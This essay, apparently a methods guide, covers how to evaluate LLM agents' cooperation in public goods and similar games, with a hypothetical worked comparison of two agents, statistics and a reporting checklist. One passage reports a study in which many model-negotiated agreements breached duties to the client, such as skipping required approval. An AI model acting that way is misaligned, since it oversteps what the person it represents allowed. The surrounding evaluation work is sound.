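A group can also do well when none of its members cares about the others. In the apple game of Perolat and colleagues, each agent learned only from the apples it collected. At first the agents moved at random, and the group collected almost as many apples as it ever would, because no agent was good enough at finding apples to strip the map. As the agents improved, they did strip it. At the low point, around the 1,500th game, they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random.

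Then the harvest recovered and slightly exceeded its original level, because the agents had learned to shoot each other with the beam rather than to show restraint. The shooting left fewer agents in play and gave the apples time to grow back. Efficiency and sustainability rose while peace fell. In a version without the beam, the agents' behavior was much less sustainable. In another experiment, only one of twelve agents had a beam. It drove the others out of a territory, harvested there sustainably and collected more apples than they did.

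*CoopEval* provides a less violent example. After selection, groups of models whose prompts told them to maximize their own points earned as much as full cooperators, and the models mostly gave self-interested reasons for their choices. The mechanisms are meant to produce this result, and it may be all a designer needs. But nearly all of the models defected when the researchers removed the mechanisms, so we shouldn't expect them to cooperate where nobody enforces a contract.

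Groups that start out altruistic can also end up worse off than selfish ones. Gupta and colleagues gave groups of agents a shared fish stock without telling them how their actions affected payoffs. Each agent had to eat a fixed amount every round. Some groups started with altruistic norms, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations", and others with selfish ones. When fish were plentiful, selfish groups of the smaller models often lasted longer, because altruistic groups sometimes caught too little and starved. When fish grew back slowly, altruistic groups of the larger models lasted longer. In the plentiful setting, the choice of model explained 28% of the variation in survival time, and the starting norms explained only 2%.

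A group that has emptied the lake can have the same survival time as a group that has let one member starve beside a full lake, so the survival measure can't distinguish between the two kinds of failure. Either the remaining stock or the number of agents still alive would show which failure occurred. The difference matters because the first group needs to catch less and the second needs to catch more.

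## A worked report on two agents with the same cooperation rate

In this hypothetical example, a company has to choose between two agents, A and B, for work in groups of four. It tests both in public goods games, and each has an average cooperation rate of 50%.

### The four conditions

Each agent plays with three copies of itself for ten rounds and has 20 tokens a round. As in the experiment with students described earlier, the company sets the contributor's return separately from the return to each other member. One contributed token then has these effects:

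| Condition | Return to contributor | Return to each other member | Private effect | Effect on others | Group effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary game | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.6 | +1.2 | +0.6 |
| Giving helps nobody | 0.4 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Giving is free | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | +1.2 | +1.2 |
| The gift loses value | 0 | 0.2 | −1 | +0.6 | −0.4 |

The company runs 30 groups of each agent in each condition.

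### From tokens to a result

In one round of the ordinary game, the four copies of B contribute 20, 18, 14 and 12 tokens, which is 64 of their 80 tokens, or 80%. The private effects total 64 × −0.6 = −38.4 and the effects on others total 64 × 1.2 = +76.8, so the group gains 38.4. Per token of endowment, the private effect is −0.48, the effect on others is +0.96 and the group gain is +0.48.

Every token in a condition has the same effects, so multiplying the cooperation rate by the effects of one token gives the same figures.

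A contributes 50% in every condition. B contributes 80% in the ordinary game, nothing when giving helps nobody, 100% when giving is free and 20% when the gift loses value. With equal weight on each condition, the averages are:

- A, private effect: (−0.30 − 0.30 + 0 − 0.50) / 4 = −0.275
- A, effect on others: (0.60 + 0 + 0.60 + 0.30) / 4 = +0.375
- B, private effect: (−0.48 + 0 + 0 − 0.20) / 4 = −0.17
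- B, effect on others: (0.96 + 0 + 1.20 + 0.12) / 4 = +0.57

The group effects are therefore +0.10 for A and +0.40 for B. This is the table to publish, with all effects per unit of endowment:

| | A gives | A: private | A: others | A: group | B gives | B: private | B: others | B: group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary game | 50% | −0.30 | +0.60 | +0.30 | 80% | −0.48 | +0.96 | +0.48 |
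| Helps nobody | 50% | −0.30 | 0 | −0.30 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Free | 50% | 0 | +0.60 | +0.60 | 100% | 0 | +1.20 | +1.20 |
| Loses value | 50% | −0.50 | +0.30 | −0.20 | 20% | −0.20 | +0.12 | −0.08 |
| Average | 50% | −0.275 | +0.375 | +0.10 | 50% | −0.17 | +0.57 | +0.40 |
| 95% interval (±) | 2.7 points | 0.018 | 0.024 | 0.020 | 1.9 points | 0.016 | 0.018 | 0.010 |

The intervals assume that the groups' average contributions have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points in each condition, except where every copy of B gave nothing or everything. The written result could read:

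> Both agents contributed half their tokens on average. Per token of endowment, A gave up 0.275, gave the other members 0.375 and added 0.10 to the group's total. B gave up 0.17, gave the others 0.57 and added 0.40. B added more than A in every condition. We weighted the four conditions equally and used one English wording and groups of identical copies of each agent.

Members of B's groups end each round with 28 tokens on average, and members of A's with 22. In these four conditions, an agent with a cooperation rate of 50% could have a group effect anywhere from −0.25 to +0.45. It would get the lowest value by giving everything where giving shrinks the total and nothing elsewhere, and the highest by doing the opposite. A's group effect is exactly in the middle of this range, the same as we would expect from an agent that chose its contributions at random.

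### Whose tokens the agent gives away

So far we have assumed that the tokens belong to the agent. If it plays for a client, the private effect is a loss to the client. When the gift loses value, B gives away a fifth of its client's tokens and leaves the group with less. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes a legal duty of loyalty, under which the benefits of an agent's actions go to the person it represents. B's free help takes no tokens from the client, but by that standard even its contributions in the ordinary game could breach a duty if the client hasn't agreed to them and can't expect anything in return.

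Such breaches may be common. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, had 17 open models negotiate refunds, bills and deposits for a simulated client. Of the agreements they reached, 48% breached at least one duty, such as getting the client's approval when required, with a range of 18% to 96% across models. Models that made more deals also tended to do better on a measure that included faithfulness to the client, so the deal rate was useful for ranking models but not for judging an individual agreement.

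We can't predict from research on people whether acting for someone else will make an agent more or less cooperative. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) cites a study in which people bargained more fairly through a programmed agent, but also work in which delegating made people more selfish or led them to cheat. The company should therefore run three versions, with the tokens belonging to the agent, to a client who wants to keep them, or to a client who wants the group to do well.

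Describing an agent's character does not replace stating a goal. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), five models played a prisoner's dilemma presented as a criminal interrogation. Qwen3-235B cooperated 7% of the time when told "You are cooperative" and 80% when told "You are selfish". The researchers suggest that it may have taken "cooperative" to mean helping the interrogators. In the earlier public goods game of Huynh and colleagues, which had no such story, the selfish description lowered cooperation to between 0% and 2%, as intended.

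### Whether the agents understood the payoffs

A's constant 50% cooperation rate is what we would expect from an agent that ignores the payoffs. To check whether A ignores them, the company can ask both agents the payoff questions suggested earlier, in separate calls.

Sometimes the mistake is in the prompt. The Arabic and Chinese prompts that Han and colleagues took from an existing framework listed the outcomes as penalties but told the model to maximize its reward. Models can also misread a consistent prompt. Huynh and colleagues thought Claude 3.5 Haiku was trying to maximize its penalties when it was prompted in Vietnamese and the payoffs were small.

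Checking the logs doesn't show whether a model understood the game. Han and colleagues point this out about their own check, which confirmed that their program had scored every pair of moves correctly. They also counted a decision as defection after three unreadable replies in a row. Under the same rule, the hypothetical test would record a contribution of zero, so the company should report how often this happened in each condition.

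### Wording, units and labels

Prompt changes that don't affect the payoffs can shift cooperation by more than 50 percentage points, the largest difference between A and B in any condition. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) described the same payoff-maximizing player to GPT-5.2 in either a paragraph or a bulleted list. Two copies playing each other cooperated 76 points less with the list. The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Changing how the prompt displayed past rounds mostly moved cooperation by less than 10 points.

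The units matter too. Han and colleagues multiplied every payoff by the same number, as in the smaller test described earlier, but at ten scales from 0.01 to 1,000:

| Cooperation rate | Lowest across ten scales | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |

The largest shifts were near the bottom of the scale. This may explain why *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) found no qualitative change after multiplying payoffs by 3 and by 10. In the same paper, raising the benefit to the partner while keeping the agent's cost fixed did make models more willing to cooperate. The returns in the hypothetical test are small decimals such as 0.2 and 0.4, so the company should repeat the test with returns stated per 10 or 100 tokens.

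The names of the options alone can determine whether a model cooperates. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, tested three older open models with 32 to 72 billion parameters. When the models answered directly, they chose "Cooperate" over "Defect" in every round of a prisoner's dilemma. They still did so when the researchers removed the game's name or rescaled the payoffs, but not when the options had neutral names. "Contribute" is also a loaded word, so one version of the test should use "Account 1" and "Account 2".

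The evidence on stories is mixed. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) estimates that presenting a game as sharing between friends raises cooperation by 31 points compared with a business setting, but it reconstructs this estimate from published rates, without new runs. In the community-project version of the game by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, Llama's contributions barely changed, from 93.5% to 94.0%.

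A model may also recognize the game. *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025) described a coordination game to 14 models and found that they could name the type of game and predict how it would end. In the hypothetical test, recognition is most likely in the ordinary game, because many published experiments have four players, 20 tokens and a return of 0.4. B might give 80% there because its training data covered such games, and base its choices on the payoffs in the unfamiliar conditions. Using five players and 17 tokens would make recognition less likely.

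The company should test in the language its agents will use. Han and colleagues found that the most cooperative language differed from model to model, and that each model was about twice as sensitive to the payoff scale in some languages as in others. They warn that the prompts weren't exact translations, so language alone may not explain these differences.

An agent's results also depend on its partners. Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, paired 23 open models in every combination, including with themselves. Pairs that represented text more similarly did better in four games that required cooperation, one of them a public goods game. Copies of one model are as similar as possible, so both A and B might do worse in mixed groups than with copies of themselves.

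### Counting groups instead of choices

Each agent makes 1,200 decisions per condition, but the company has only 30 independent observations, because the four copies see and react to each other's contributions. If the group averages have a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error is 15/√30, or 2.7 points. If individual contributions have a standard deviation of 25 points, treating all 1,200 as independent would give a standard error of 25/√1,200, or 0.7 points, and a confidence interval almost four times too narrow.

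In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) reanalyzed two tests and found errors of this size. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by treating every question as independent. On a mathematics test with each question in several languages, it was 1.9 times as large, so translating a game doesn't produce a new independent observation either.

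*Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) studied groups of eight copies that talked for 30 rounds and then answered an unrelated personality questionnaire. Counting each agent as an independent sample would have overstated the effective sample size by a factor of up to 1.91. The agents' answers changed after they talked, but about three-quarters of that change also appeared in agents that wrote the same amount alone, so the change itself is weak evidence that the agents influenced each other. In a public goods game, the copies respond directly to each other's contributions, so they are probably less independent than the agents in that study.

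The choice of prompt wording adds uncertainty that running more groups can't remove. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) examined tests in which one model grades another's answers. Standard errors that didn't account for prompt wording and the choice of grader were 53% to 70% too small, and the problem got worse with more data.

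Suppose that switching wordings in the hypothetical test shifts average contributions with a standard deviation of 10 points. For a claim about the game in general, 30 groups with one wording give a standard error of √(10² + 15²/30), or 10.4 points. Five wordings with six groups each require the same number of runs but give a standard error about half as large, √(10²/5 + 15²/30), or 5.2 points. To calculate the interval, the company should resample whole wordings, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions together with all their paraphrases.

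A and B should also face the same wordings, so the company can compare them on each one. Miller recommends these paired comparisons because they cancel much of the variation between questions. If the effects of wording on A and B have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the part of the variance in their difference that comes from wording.

### How much each condition should count

Both agents have a rate of 50% only because the four conditions count equally. If the company added a second game in which giving helps nobody, B's average would fall to 40% although B itself hadn't changed. The next table puts 70% of the weight on one condition and 10% on each of the others:

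| Condition with 70% of the weight | A gives | A: private | A: group | B gives | B: private | B: group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary game | 50% | −0.29 | +0.22 | 68% | −0.36 | +0.45 |
| Giving helps nobody | 50% | −0.29 | −0.14 | 20% | −0.07 | +0.16 |

The choice of weights determines whether B looks more or less cooperative than A, and whether it gives up more or less of its own payoff. But B's group effect is higher than A's in each of the four conditions, so it is higher with any set of weights, and the company can publish that finding without defending a particular weighting.

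Any choice of weights, including equal weights, is a value judgement. Weighting each situation by how often it occurs in the agents' work would help the company predict the total effect, but the company may care more about a rare loss to a client than about frequent small gains to the group. The group effect also involves a value judgement, because it counts a token for the agent the same as a token for someone else.

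Averaging over models raises the same problem. In Han and colleagues' data, changing the payoff scale moved an individual model's cooperation rate by 25 points on average, but it moved the average of all five models by only 15 points because some rates rose while others fell. The researchers describe the result as an artificial average agent that no real model resembles.

### What to report and what it costs

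A report on such a test should contain:

1. The full prompts, including the goal, whom the agent acts for and the names of the options.
2. The exact model versions and dates. Zheng and colleagues used different DeepSeek identifiers for the runs with and without interaction, so a change of model could explain part of that difference.
3. The payoff formula and the effects of one cooperative choice in each condition.
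4. The partners, the number of rounds and whether the agents knew when the game would end.
5. The cooperation rate and all three effects for each condition, before any averages.
6. The number of independent groups, with intervals calculated from them.
7. The answers to the payoff questions and the share of unreadable replies.
8. The results for each wording, language and payoff scale, and a list of what the researchers didn't vary.
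9. The weights, and which conclusions change under other weights.

Testing both agents in only the ordinary game takes 60 groups. Testing them in all four conditions takes 240 groups, or 9,600 decisions. Using five wordings requires no extra groups if the company divides the existing ones among them. Repeating everything for two kinds of client would triple the total to 720 groups, and adding a second language would double that to 1,440.

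Few studies need every combination. Ye and colleagues advise varying the features most likely to affect the particular claim, trying several alternatives for each, and testing several model families before making claims about language models in general. To support the claim that B responds to whether its help reaches anyone, the company should start by varying the goal, the prompt format and the payoff units, and can vary the display of past rounds later.

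The four-condition test would probably be affordable for small models that answer directly. Han and colleagues paid between $3.68 and $67 per model for 40,000 decisions at list prices. At those rates, the test's 4,800 decisions per agent would cost between about 45 cents and $8. An agent that reasons at length before each contribution would cost far more, because the replies in their study averaged only two tokens (the word fragments that providers charge for).
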